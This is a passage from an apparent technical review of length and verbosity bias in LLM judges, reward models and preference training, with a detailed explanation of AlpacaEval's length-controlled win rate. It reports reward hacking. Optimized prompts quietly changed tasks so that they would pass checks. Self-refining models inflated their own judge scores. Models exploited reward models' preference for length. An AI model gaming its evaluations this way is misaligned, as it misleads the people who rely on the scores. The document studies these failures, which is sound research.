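| TextGrad | 14.7 | 86% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 | 37% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 2.2 | 31% | 75.7% |

TextGrad's prompts were about three times as long as PrefPO's, with a gain of two percentage points that is well within the margin of error. The length figures are averages over every prompt in the final pool, including intermediate versions. Length also varies a lot from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 10.75 for TextGrad's length ratio.

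One of the original tasks was to write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with a fixed question as its last line. TextGrad's prompt for it was 4,002 characters long. It prohibited apostrophes and accented letters in the poem, listed the permitted character codes, and told the model to confirm that the final character had code 63, the question mark. PrefPO's prompt had 350 characters and the minimal version had 302, and all three prompts passed every run.

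In the gaming that Singhal and colleagues describe, the prompt changes the task to make it easier to pass. An instruction to write at least 50 sentences became one to write exactly 65. A limit of 300 words became 200, and some prompts banned words that the original task allowed. So a prompt can get longer while the required output gets shorter. GPT-4.1 flagged these cases by majority vote over three runs, and no person checked the flags. Nobody had optimized the original prompts, so the 12.8% is probably close to the judge's false alarm rate. That rate is too low to explain the difference between 86% and 37%, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

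The rewriter is a more likely cause of this growth than verbosity bias. PrefPO's judge compares only the outputs, on requirements that a program can check, and the final choice depends on the pass rate, so a prompt gains no advantage from being longer. Each critique identifies a failure, and the obvious response is to add a rule, while the score gives no reward for removing one. When Singhal and colleagues told the rewriter to make minimal changes, growth fell from 4.7-fold to 2.2-fold with the same judge.

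This explanation fits the greater growth of TextGrad's prompts, since TextGrad revises the same prompt in every round and its additions accumulate. PrefPO rewrites whichever of two prompts lost, which may be an early, short one. TextGrad's prompts also reached about 10,000 characters on a set of reasoning tasks with known answers, where a preference for long answers should matter little. Most of this extra text may be unnecessary, since PrefPO reached 90% of its final pass rate within the first five of 15 rounds.

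Singhal and colleagues were testing their own method, PrefPO, and TextGrad was its only competitor on IFEval-Hard. They also asked 16 of their company's researchers and engineers to rate a sample of prompts for readability, precision and ease of maintenance, without telling them which optimizer had written each one. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 points out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.60, but the raters agreed only slightly more than chance, so the ratings are much weaker evidence than the character counts.

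Optimization can also make prompts shorter. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Spotify developed a prompt for summarizing a listener's habits in a few paragraphs. Engineers wrote seven versions by hand and scored the results with language-model judges. The longest version did best on factual accuracy and coherence, while a shorter one did best on specificity. The engineers then used two automatic optimizers, MIPROv2 and BootstrapFewShot, to search for a prompt that maximized the average of their evaluation metrics. The resulting prompt had about 2,000 tokens, a third the length of the best handwritten one.

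The different starting points probably explain part of the contrast. Spotify's engineers had already written thousands of tokens of instructions, whereas an IFEval-Hard prompt starts as a short request. The optimizers also differ. MIPROv2 proposes a set of instructions and examples and searches for the best combination, so it doesn't have to build each candidate on the last one. Useless text doesn't fully explain why Spotify's prompt got shorter, because when Fazelnia and colleagues used a compression program to cut the instructions to about 1,800 tokens, more than a quarter of the summaries no longer had a valid format.

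### Growth of the output under repeated rewriting

Measurements of output length over successive rounds of prompt optimization against a judge are hard to find. PrefPO reports the length of prompts, and the Spotify study reports the length of the instructions rather than the summaries. The closest substitutes are experiments in which a model repeatedly rewrites a single answer, but these usually track scores instead of length.

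One experiment suggests that answers can grow without any judge. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) had a model critique and rewrite an answer, then had the same model judge the new version against the old one. The process stopped when the judge preferred the old version, or after ten rounds. In an example without the judge, the answer became wordier with each rewrite. With the judge, the process ended with the second answer because the judge did not prefer the third.

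This single illustrative example is little evidence about average growth, but it shows that the rewriter's own tendency to add text can be enough to cause growth, and that a judge can limit it. This judge's instructions included conciseness as a criterion. A judge that strongly favored length would approve the added text and let the process continue.

In terms of the earlier formula, growth in each round has two parts:

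$$\Delta L = g + r \cdot s \cdot e_n$$

The new term, $g$, is the average difference in length between a rewrite and the draft it came from. A correction that brings $r$ down to zero does not change $g$. If every rewrite adds 50 tokens and the program accepts one each round, the answer still grows by 500 tokens in ten rounds.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a judge's scores with people's over five rounds of rewriting. They started with 23 personal essays from college applications. In each round, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted first as the judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and then as the author, rewriting it. The score covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Three human raters scored each version by the same criteria without seeing the other versions of that essay.

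With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The raters saw continuing improvement only in grammar. Their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or eventually declined. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but the human scores for its later essays were rising.

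An author can easily imitate depth and detail by adding text, so growing length may have contributed to the inflation. However, Pan and colleagues analyse scores, not length, and one of their results points to a different cause. When a second copy of GPT-3.5 scored the essays without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. A fixed preference for longer essays would have inflated those scores too. The inflation was clearest when author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, and it became statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. A judge that has read the whole history may come to misread the criteria in the same way as the author. The drift formula leaves out this possibility because it treats the judge as fixed.

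### Growth under training on a reward

Training provides much better evidence on output length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues took 7-billion-parameter Llama models already trained to follow instructions and trained them further against the three reward models. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for chatbots, with a penalty that discouraged the model from straying too far from its original word choices.

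Answers grew longer in all three settings. To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. The rest of the increase came from answers moving into longer bins. For WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, and only about 0.02 of that came from higher-scoring answers of similar length.

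They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores everything except length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer $y$ has exactly $L$ tokens, and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. The target $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. OpenAI models that simulate human raters then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's answers on 500 new prompts.

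| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Length after training on the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length after training on length alone | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

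In this test, the length-only reward did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

The result does not show that the simulated raters simply preferred longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of its comparisons. The model trained on length alone wrote shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, and won 56%. Removing the penalty for diverging from the starting model raised the average length to 167 tokens but lowered the win rate to 53%. Singhal, Xu and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the model lengthens its answers by adding description. If they are right, some of the added length was useful to readers, or at least led the raters to favor the answers, though the raters may themselves be biased toward length.

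The 2% for WebGPT is also less reliable because training lengthened the answers so much that few length bins contained answers from both before and after. With a stronger penalty for straying from the starting model, the answers averaged 120 tokens and the share rose to 15%. For Stack, the answers were already close to the maximum length before training, which may be why more of the gain came from qualities other than length.

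PPO added 130 tokens on WebGPT, more than four times the 30 that the drift formula predicts for one round of best-of-eight. On Stack it added 54 tokens, about twice the formula's prediction for that dataset, and on RLCD it added 35, slightly less than predicted. Training can act like many rounds of selection in which each round starts from the length reached in the last, but how much length it adds depends on the room left for growth and on the penalty.

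The training data only mildly favored longer answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer would agree with the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet the WebGPT reward model, whose data favored length least, had the strongest correlation between length and reward. It was also the least accurate, choosing the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time. Singhal, Xu and colleagues found that the models learned little from most examples, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favor the longer answer. A reward model that can't learn what makes an answer good may rely on length instead.

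When Stack's data was balanced so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, training shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148, and these won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO's answers. The same balancing failed for RLCD, whose reward model still correlated with length at 0.62, and for WebGPT, whose reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Changes to the PPO stage, including a length penalty, usually reduced the growth in length, but the answers always ended up longer than the starting model's.

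### Models that judge their own answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, the reward model stays the same throughout training. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the model being trained, Meta's open model Llama 2 70B, as its own judge, so the judge changes from round to round along with the answers. In each round, the model writes four answers to each new prompt and scores them out of five for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. Direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model, then makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

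Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one strengthens the signal about length. By the drift formula, the highest-scoring of four answers is on average $1.03\,r\,s$ longer than the mean and the lowest-scoring is shorter by the same amount, so the two differ by twice that. With a correlation $r$ of 0.3 and a spread $s$ of 150 tokens, the difference is about 93 tokens.

The average AlpacaEval answer grew from 1,092 characters before the first self-rewarding round to 1,552 after it and 2,552 after the second. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The second round added more than twice as many characters as the first. Growth may have compounded as the model's answers became longer and more varied, but the second round also used more training pairs (6,942, compared with 3,964 in the first).

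Yuan and colleagues point out that length may have contributed to the higher win rates. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, they also preferred the later models' answers. This suggests some real improvement, unless they shared the judge's bias toward longer answers.

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the same procedure on a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. They also reported the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

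| Self-rewarding rounds | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,549 | 16.1% | 23.5% |
| 1 | 1,916 | 26.1% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 2,446 | 27.2% | 24.8% |
| 3 | 2,871 | 28.4% | 24.0% |

The first round seems to have improved the model somewhat. After that, the answers grew by another 50%, the raw win rate kept rising, and the length-controlled rate fell almost back to where it started. A developer who watched only the raw win rate would have trained for two more rounds, which probably didn't improve the answers.

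Zhou and colleagues' own method trains on a pair only if two ways of extracting a preference from the model agree on the better answer, and it penalizes length in the later rounds. With this method, by contrast, average length hardly changed between the first and third rounds (2,122 and 2,161 characters), while the length-controlled win rate rose from 28.8% to 35.0%. On a weaker version of Mistral, the same method doubled the length of the answers and more than doubled the length-controlled win rate, so longer answers are not proof that training has gone wrong.

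How training pairs are selected also affects length directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a related method with a length control. Turning this control off made the answers longer, raised the raw win rate and lowered the length-controlled win rate.

### How wordy recent models are

If developers have spent years training models on rewards that favour length, one might expect released models to be wordy even when a short answer would do. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, test this with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Of these, 126 ask for a single fact, 118 ask for one line of code, and 60 are too vague or empty to answer, such as "help" or a bare number. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest reply that was still correct and clear. The score is the number of characters by which a model's reply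 exceeds it:

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ \text{length of reply} - \text{length of shortest sufficient reply})$$

They took the median number of excess characters for each type of prompt and averaged the three medians. Among 76 models, the average ranged from 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Z.AI. GPT-5.2 had 87, Claude Opus 4.5 had 97, Gemini 3 Pro had 226 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 426. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only the name, while DeepSeek V3.2 added a list of facts about Jupiter's size, mass, composition and Great Red Spot.

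The averages combine very different results for different types of prompt. GPT-5's replies were only 8.5 characters longer than the shortest reply on factual questions, but 272.5 characters longer on vague or empty input. GPT-4o was concise in both cases but added almost 400 characters to a line of code. When the prompt was just "42", Gemini 3 Flash described the number's significance in chemistry, baseball and science fiction.

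Newer models were slightly wordier. Across the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, so date explains about 4% of the variation. A correlation that small could easily arise by chance in a sample of this size. The data include no models released after December 2025.

YapBench can't show that optimization against judges caused this wordiness, because it measures finished models, not their training. Two of its results fit poorly with the simplest form of that explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least wordy model, even though OpenAI trained it with human feedback. Excess characters also fell across GLM versions, from 1,427 for GLM-4.5 to 931 for GLM-4.6 and only 66 for GLM-4.7, which was the fourth least wordy of the 76 models.

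## How the length-controlled win rate is computed

Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled win rate in 2024 to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

The model never wrote the equal-length answers, so Dubois and colleagues use the judge's existing verdicts to estimate how those answers would have scored. They fit a formula that predicts each verdict from the model, the difference in length and the instruction, then use it to predict the verdicts for a length difference of zero. This requires no new calls to the judge, so anyone can recompute the scores of older models. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the length-controlled rate became the benchmark's default on 12 March 2024, though the leaderboard still shows the raw rate beside it.

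### Three terms in a logistic regression

A logistic regression adds up several terms and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function, written here as $\sigma$. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, the formula is

$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

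The model term is the difference in strength between the two models. Without the other two terms, the formula would reduce to Bradley-Terry.

In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences between the two models' answers. Dividing by $s$ puts wordy and terse models on a common scale. The formula doesn't subtract the average difference, as standardizing usually would, so zero still means the two answers are equally long.

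The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. It is 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three. Most of the effect of length therefore comes from the first standard deviation, and a few very long answers can't dominate the fit. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected strongly diminishing returns to extra length. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how closely the verdicts for this pair of models follow length.

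The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. The number $\gamma_x$ describes how difficult instruction $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ describes how much the other model's chances depend on that difficulty. The choice of model doesn't affect how difficult an instruction is for the baseline, so leaving this term out wouldn't necessarily distort the comparison. Including it explains some of the variation in the verdicts, which makes the other estimates more precise.

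### Fitting the regression

All models on the leaderboard share the same difficulty values, so Dubois and colleagues estimate those first and keep them fixed:

1. They fit one regression to the verdicts on all models, with $\psi_m-\psi_b$ set to 1, and keep only the 805 values of $\gamma_x$.
2. For each model separately, they fit the model term, the length coefficient and the instruction coefficient to that model's 805 verdicts.
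3. They set the length term to zero, predict the probability of winning on every instruction, and average the predictions.

With 128 models, this means estimating 1,189 numbers from about 103,000 verdicts, which is plenty of data overall. But each model's length coefficient depends on only 805 verdicts. Dubois and colleagues use cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients to limit overfitting. The penalty on the length coefficient is weak and is meant to blunt attacks that deliberately shorten a model's bad answers.

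Step 2 treats each model separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. Re-estimating the difficulty values with every new entry would make them slightly more accurate but would also keep changing the published scores.

### One comparison worked by hand

Suppose the model term is −0.4, so the model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, and the length coefficient is 0.9. On an instruction of average difficulty ($\gamma_x = 0$), the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The sum is

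$$-0.4 + 0.9 \times \tanh(1) = -0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.762 \approx 0.285$$

and $\sigma(0.285)$ is about 0.57. The formula predicts that the model wins with a probability of 57%. At equal length, the second term disappears and $\sigma(-0.4)$ leaves 40%. The extra length turned a likely loss into a likely win.

Making the answer longer still would help much less. At two standard deviations the predicted probability is 61%, and at three it is 62%.

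The length-controlled win rate is the average of the equal-length predictions over all $N$ instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

For three instructions with difficulties of 1, 0 and −1 and an instruction coefficient of 1, the predictions are 65%, 40% and 20%, and the length-controlled win rate is about 41%.

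This score keeps two basic properties of the raw win rate. A model gets exactly 50% against itself, because every term is then zero. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of all three terms, including the length term because $\tanh(-u) = -\tanh(u)$, so the two probabilities still add up to one. In the example, the model and the baseline have win probabilities of 57% and 43% before the correction, and 40% and 60% after it. Dubois and colleagues point out that any added term would preserve both properties if it is zero for identical models and changes sign when the models are swapped, so the regression can also correct for features other than length.

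The formula can predict the results of matches the judge never evaluated. If two models have model terms of −0.4 and −1.0 against the same baseline, the difference is 0.6. The first should therefore beat the second about 65% of the time on an instruction of average difficulty when their responses are equally long. This assumes that strength against the baseline carries over to other opponents.

### The tests from 2024

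Dubois and colleagues first tested how much changing the prompt could change the score. They told six models either to be concise without leaving out anything necessary or to answer in as much detail as possible, and compared the results with the models' usual answers.

| Model | Raw: usual | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Controlled: usual | Controlled: concise | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
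| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 50.0% | 22.9% | 64.3% | 50.0% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3% | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.7% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8% | 9.4% | 23.2% | 30.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7% | 9.2% | 24.4% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% | 7.4% | 12.8% | 19.3% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

They summarize the effect as "gameability", the standard deviation of a model's three scores divided by their mean. Length control reduced it from 26% to 10% on average. (AlpacaEval's documentation gives a reduction from about 21% to 6%.)

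The improvement is uneven, though. For the baseline, the gap between the concise and detailed scores fell from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it almost disappeared. For Claude 2.1 it fell only from 15 points to 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap grew slightly in absolute terms, and Alpaca's scores varied about as much relative to their mean as before. A request for more detail still raised Claude 2.1's score from 25.3% to 30.3%, level with GPT-4's usual answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the controlled rate of one Llama 3 model ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write. The test can't show whether these remaining differences are bias that the regression missed or whether the more detailed answers are really better.

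Their second test compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's using the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Across 38 models, the correlation rose from 0.94 for the raw win rate to 0.98 for the controlled one. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The p-value for the difference from MT-Bench, which had scores for only 34 of Arena's models, was 0.06. The designers also compared several correction methods on this same correlation, which probably makes the winner look slightly better than it would on new models.

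A correlation this high is easier to reach when the models differ greatly in quality. LMSYS (2024), the group then behind Chatbot Arena, tested only 20 top models and found a correlation of 0.908 for the controlled rate, about the same as MT-Bench's 0.913. On a stricter measure of agreement that accounts for confidence intervals, AlpacaEval scored 81.2% and MT-Bench 26.1%. LMSYS was presenting its own benchmark, Arena-Hard, which scored higher on both measures.

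Length control also rearranged the leaderboard of March 2024. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
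| Contextual AI's Mistral model | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with best-of-16 sampling ranked above Claude 3 Opus before the correction but scored 10 points below it afterward. Proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers, mostly rose, while the largest falls were among open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open-model developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. Changes in rank can exaggerate the effect because many weak models have nearly the same score. Guanaco, for example, fell 12 places after losing only half a point.

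### Length-balanced and length-normalized win rates

People in the AlpacaEval community had proposed two simpler corrections, and Dubois and colleagues tested a version of each.

The length-balanced win rate splits the instructions into those where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter. It then averages the two groups' win rates with equal weight. Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 700 of 805 instructions and wins 60% of those, but wins only 30% of the other 105. Its raw win rate is 56%, and its length-balanced rate is 45%.

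This method needs enough answers in both groups. If the model had written the shorter answer only 20 times, the win rate in that group would have a standard error of about 10 points, yet that win rate would still make up half the score. The groups are also crude, since an answer that is ten characters longer counts the same as one that is 2,000 characters longer.

The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a number that grows with the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues got the best results with a logistic function of that difference. The method needs no regression and no minimum number of short answers, but its result is no longer a proper win rate. Suppose the divisor is 1.2 for the wordier of two models and 0.8 for the other. If the wordier model wins 70% of the time, it scores 58.3% and its opponent scores 37.5%, which add up to less than 100%. With the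 same 0.8 divisor, a terse model that won 90% of its comparisons would score 112.5%.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gameability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% |

Length control did best on both measures, although normalization came close and was more robust to deliberately truncated answers. With 38 models, a difference of 0.02 in correlation is weak evidence that either method is better. The stronger argument for the regression is that its result still has the properties of a win rate.

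### Useful detail and padding

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a variable on the path between a cause and its effect. They want to estimate only the "controlled direct effect", the effect of changing the model while holding length fixed.

Extra length usually comes from extra content, so controlling for length can also remove the effect of that content. Suppose a judge has no verbosity bias, and a model adds a worked example to half of its answers. The examples are useful, so the judge prefers those answers to the baseline's 70% of the time. The other half are as long as the baseline's, and the judge prefers them 40% of the time, so the raw win rate is 55%. Because the model wins more often when its answers are longer, the regression attributes the difference to length and gives a controlled rate of about 40%, which leaves out the benefit of the examples even though the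 judge was unbiased.

Hu and colleagues provide a test of this, because they recorded the length-controlled rate alongside the human and raw win rates for GPT-4's concise and detailed answers. They also tested a third prompt, "quality enhancement", which was meant to make answers as good as possible.

| Prompt | Human raters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
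| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw rate was within about five points of the human figure in every row, while the controlled rate differed from it by 7 to 24 points. The raters preferred the quality-enhanced answers two thirds of the time, but length control ranked them slightly below GPT-4's usual answers and also reversed the order of the detailed and quality-enhanced answers.

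Dubois and colleagues validated the controlled rate against Chatbot Arena, whose voters can see how long the answers are. Visible length therefore probably doesn't explain why the rate didn't match the choices of Hu and colleagues' raters. A better explanation is that length varied for different reasons in the two tests. The models on a leaderboard differ in wordiness partly because of their developers' choices, which may have little to do with quality, so removing the effect of length improves the ranking. Hu and colleagues changed what a single model put into its answers, and much of the added length was content that the raters wanted.

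In the human judgments that AlpacaEval's designers collected for the first version of the benchmark, people chose the longer answer 64% of the time when two answers differed by more than 30 characters. The GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of raters in 62.2% of cases, nearly as often as a single human rater did (65.7%). If people chose longer answers because they were better, the judge's verbosity bias was only about four points, and setting the whole length term to zero removes far more than the bias. If they were impressed by length itself, removing the term is justified. The designers lean towards the second view, but AlpacaEval's leaderboard page says it is unclear whether wordier answers are more useful in practice.

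### Models whose answers are always longer

Besides overcorrecting, the method can fail when answers vary too little in length for the regression, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. Estimating how a model would do at the baseline's length requires some answers near that length. Statisticians call this requirement positivity, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for it.

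The length correction may mostly fail for a model whose answers are always much longer than the baseline's. If every answer is at least three standard deviations longer, the tanh is close to 1 for every instruction, so the length term is practically a constant, just like the model term. A model term of −0.4 with a length coefficient of 0.685 then predicts a 57% chance of winning on an average instruction, and so does a model term of 0.285 with a length coefficient of zero. Both fit the data about equally well, but the first gives a controlled rate of 40% and the second gives 57%. The penalty on the length coefficient favours the second fit, which makes no correction for length.

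*Anchored Preference Optimization* describes a suspected but unconfirmed violation of positivity. Training Llama 3 8B on answers from a stronger model made its own answers 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate then looked too high compared with its score on MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers. The researchers suggest prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers, so that the regression can compare answers of different lengths.

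In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case. They trained a Mistral 7B model for three rounds on preferences from GPT-4o, without controlling for length, and its average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. GPT-4o's answers in the training data averaged less than 1,500. Yet the final model's win rate against GPT-4o was 18.5% without length control and 18.4% with it. The judge may not have favored such long answers, or the regression may have failed to detect that it did. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the correction for answers of this length.

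Their results with Llama 3.1 8B show a different problem, which is that length control can reverse the order of two models whose responses have almost the same average length. They compared the original model and a version trained with direct preference optimization, each against GPT-4 from June 2023. The original model's responses averaged 2,237 characters and the trained version's averaged 2,173. Length control lowered the original model's win rate from 62.2% to 49.6% and raised the trained version's from 54.1% to 66.4%.

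This can happen because each model has its own length coefficient. If a model's longer answers tend to lose, the coefficient is negative, and the correction rewards the model for writing more than the baseline. That is the likely explanation here, since GPT-4's answers are usually short. But it seems unlikely that the judge favored length in one model and penalized it in a closely related one. The coefficient probably also reflects which questions a model answers at length. If a model writes the most on the questions that are hardest for it, length will appear to cause its losses. The instruction term is meant to account for some of this effect, but it measures how difficult a question is for the baseline, which may differ from how difficult it is for the model.

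### AlpacaEval and its metric in 2026

AlpacaEval's leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024 and includes no leading models from 2025 or 2026, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a reference page by the software vendor Klu. The code has had small changes since then, including an option added in August 2025 to use GPT-4.1 as the judge. Beam's *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, a page that tracks activity on open-source projects, lists the code as stale.

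A system based on a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 leads the final leaderboard with a length-controlled win rate of 78.5%, excluding an entry built to expose the benchmark's weaknesses. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o had 57.5% in the July 2024 snapshot. Klu cautions against reading differences between the two snapshots as direct gains, but a gap this large suggests that the top of the leaderboard mostly reflects optimization for AlpacaEval.

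Researchers still use the length-controlled win rate widely, mainly to compare methods of training on preferences. It is the primary AlpacaEval measure in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), because judges favour longer answers, and in *LSC-DPO* (2026), because preference training can make answers longer. Which method wins can depend on whether the win rate is length-controlled. In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), the proposed method trails ordinary direct preference optimization on the raw win rate (44.8% to 47.5%) but leads on the length-controlled one (49.0% to 48.2%).

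A lead of 0.8 points means very little, although AlpacaEval's output can make it look reliable. In Tsai and colleagues' evaluations, the software reported standard errors of up to 1.9 points for the raw win rate and at most 0.26 for the length-controlled rate. The length-controlled rate's standard error includes only the error in fitting the regression. It leaves out the sampling error from using 805 particular instructions, so it can't show whether one model is better than another.

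Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, because the judge and the baseline vary. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* uses the original GPT-4 Turbo judge. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline but uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. Tsai and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge, with two other baselines. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) compares its models with text-davinci-003, the much weaker baseline from AlpacaEval's first version. In that study, length control lowered the score of the model with the longest answers by 4.6 points.

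In Dubois and colleagues' results, a model's score depends considerably on the judge. GPT-4 from June 2023 scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. All three judges ranked the five tested models in the same order, so rankings may depend less on the judge than scores do. However, Tsai and colleagues point out that the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena applies only to the original judge and baseline.

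*Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies the formula outside AlpacaEval, to translations, and finds that the controlled and raw rates agree within one or two points. That makes sense, because the source text largely determines how long a translation should be. The study sets a minimum of about 400 items per comparison for the controlled rate and reports only raw rates for smaller groups.

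Other papers omit the length correction. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses AlpacaEval's instructions but reports only the raw win rate, and tells the judge not to prefer an answer merely because it is longer. This is probably a poor substitute, because such warnings have helped little in other experiments.

Even a correctly computed length-controlled win rate may not carry over to another benchmark. *LSC-DPO* re-evaluated a set of published Llama 3 models on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Every preference-trained model scored below the supervised baseline, in contrast to the results on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. *LSC-DPO* responded by making AlpacaEval and MT-Bench its main evaluations, but the disagreement is at least as good a reason to doubt the AlpacaEval gains as to rely less on Arena-Hard.

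## Controlling for formatting as well as length

The length-controlled win rate doesn't correct for formatting, so a model can still gain from bold text and lists if the judge favors them. Dubois and colleagues had pointed out that their regression could include other features. In August 2024 the team behind Chatbot Arena applied the idea to human votes and called it style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* presents the method as a way to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked so low.

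### Four extra terms in the Bradley-Terry regression

Style control keeps the Bradley-Terry model's difference in strength and adds one term for each of four features, which are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold elements and lists:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\xi_A-\xi_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$, and the style coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly votes depend on that difference. The leaderboard fits the strengths $\xi$ and the style coefficients together on all the votes, then ranks models by $\xi$ alone. This is equivalent to comparing models with every style difference set to zero.

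LMSYS measures each difference relative to the pair's total:

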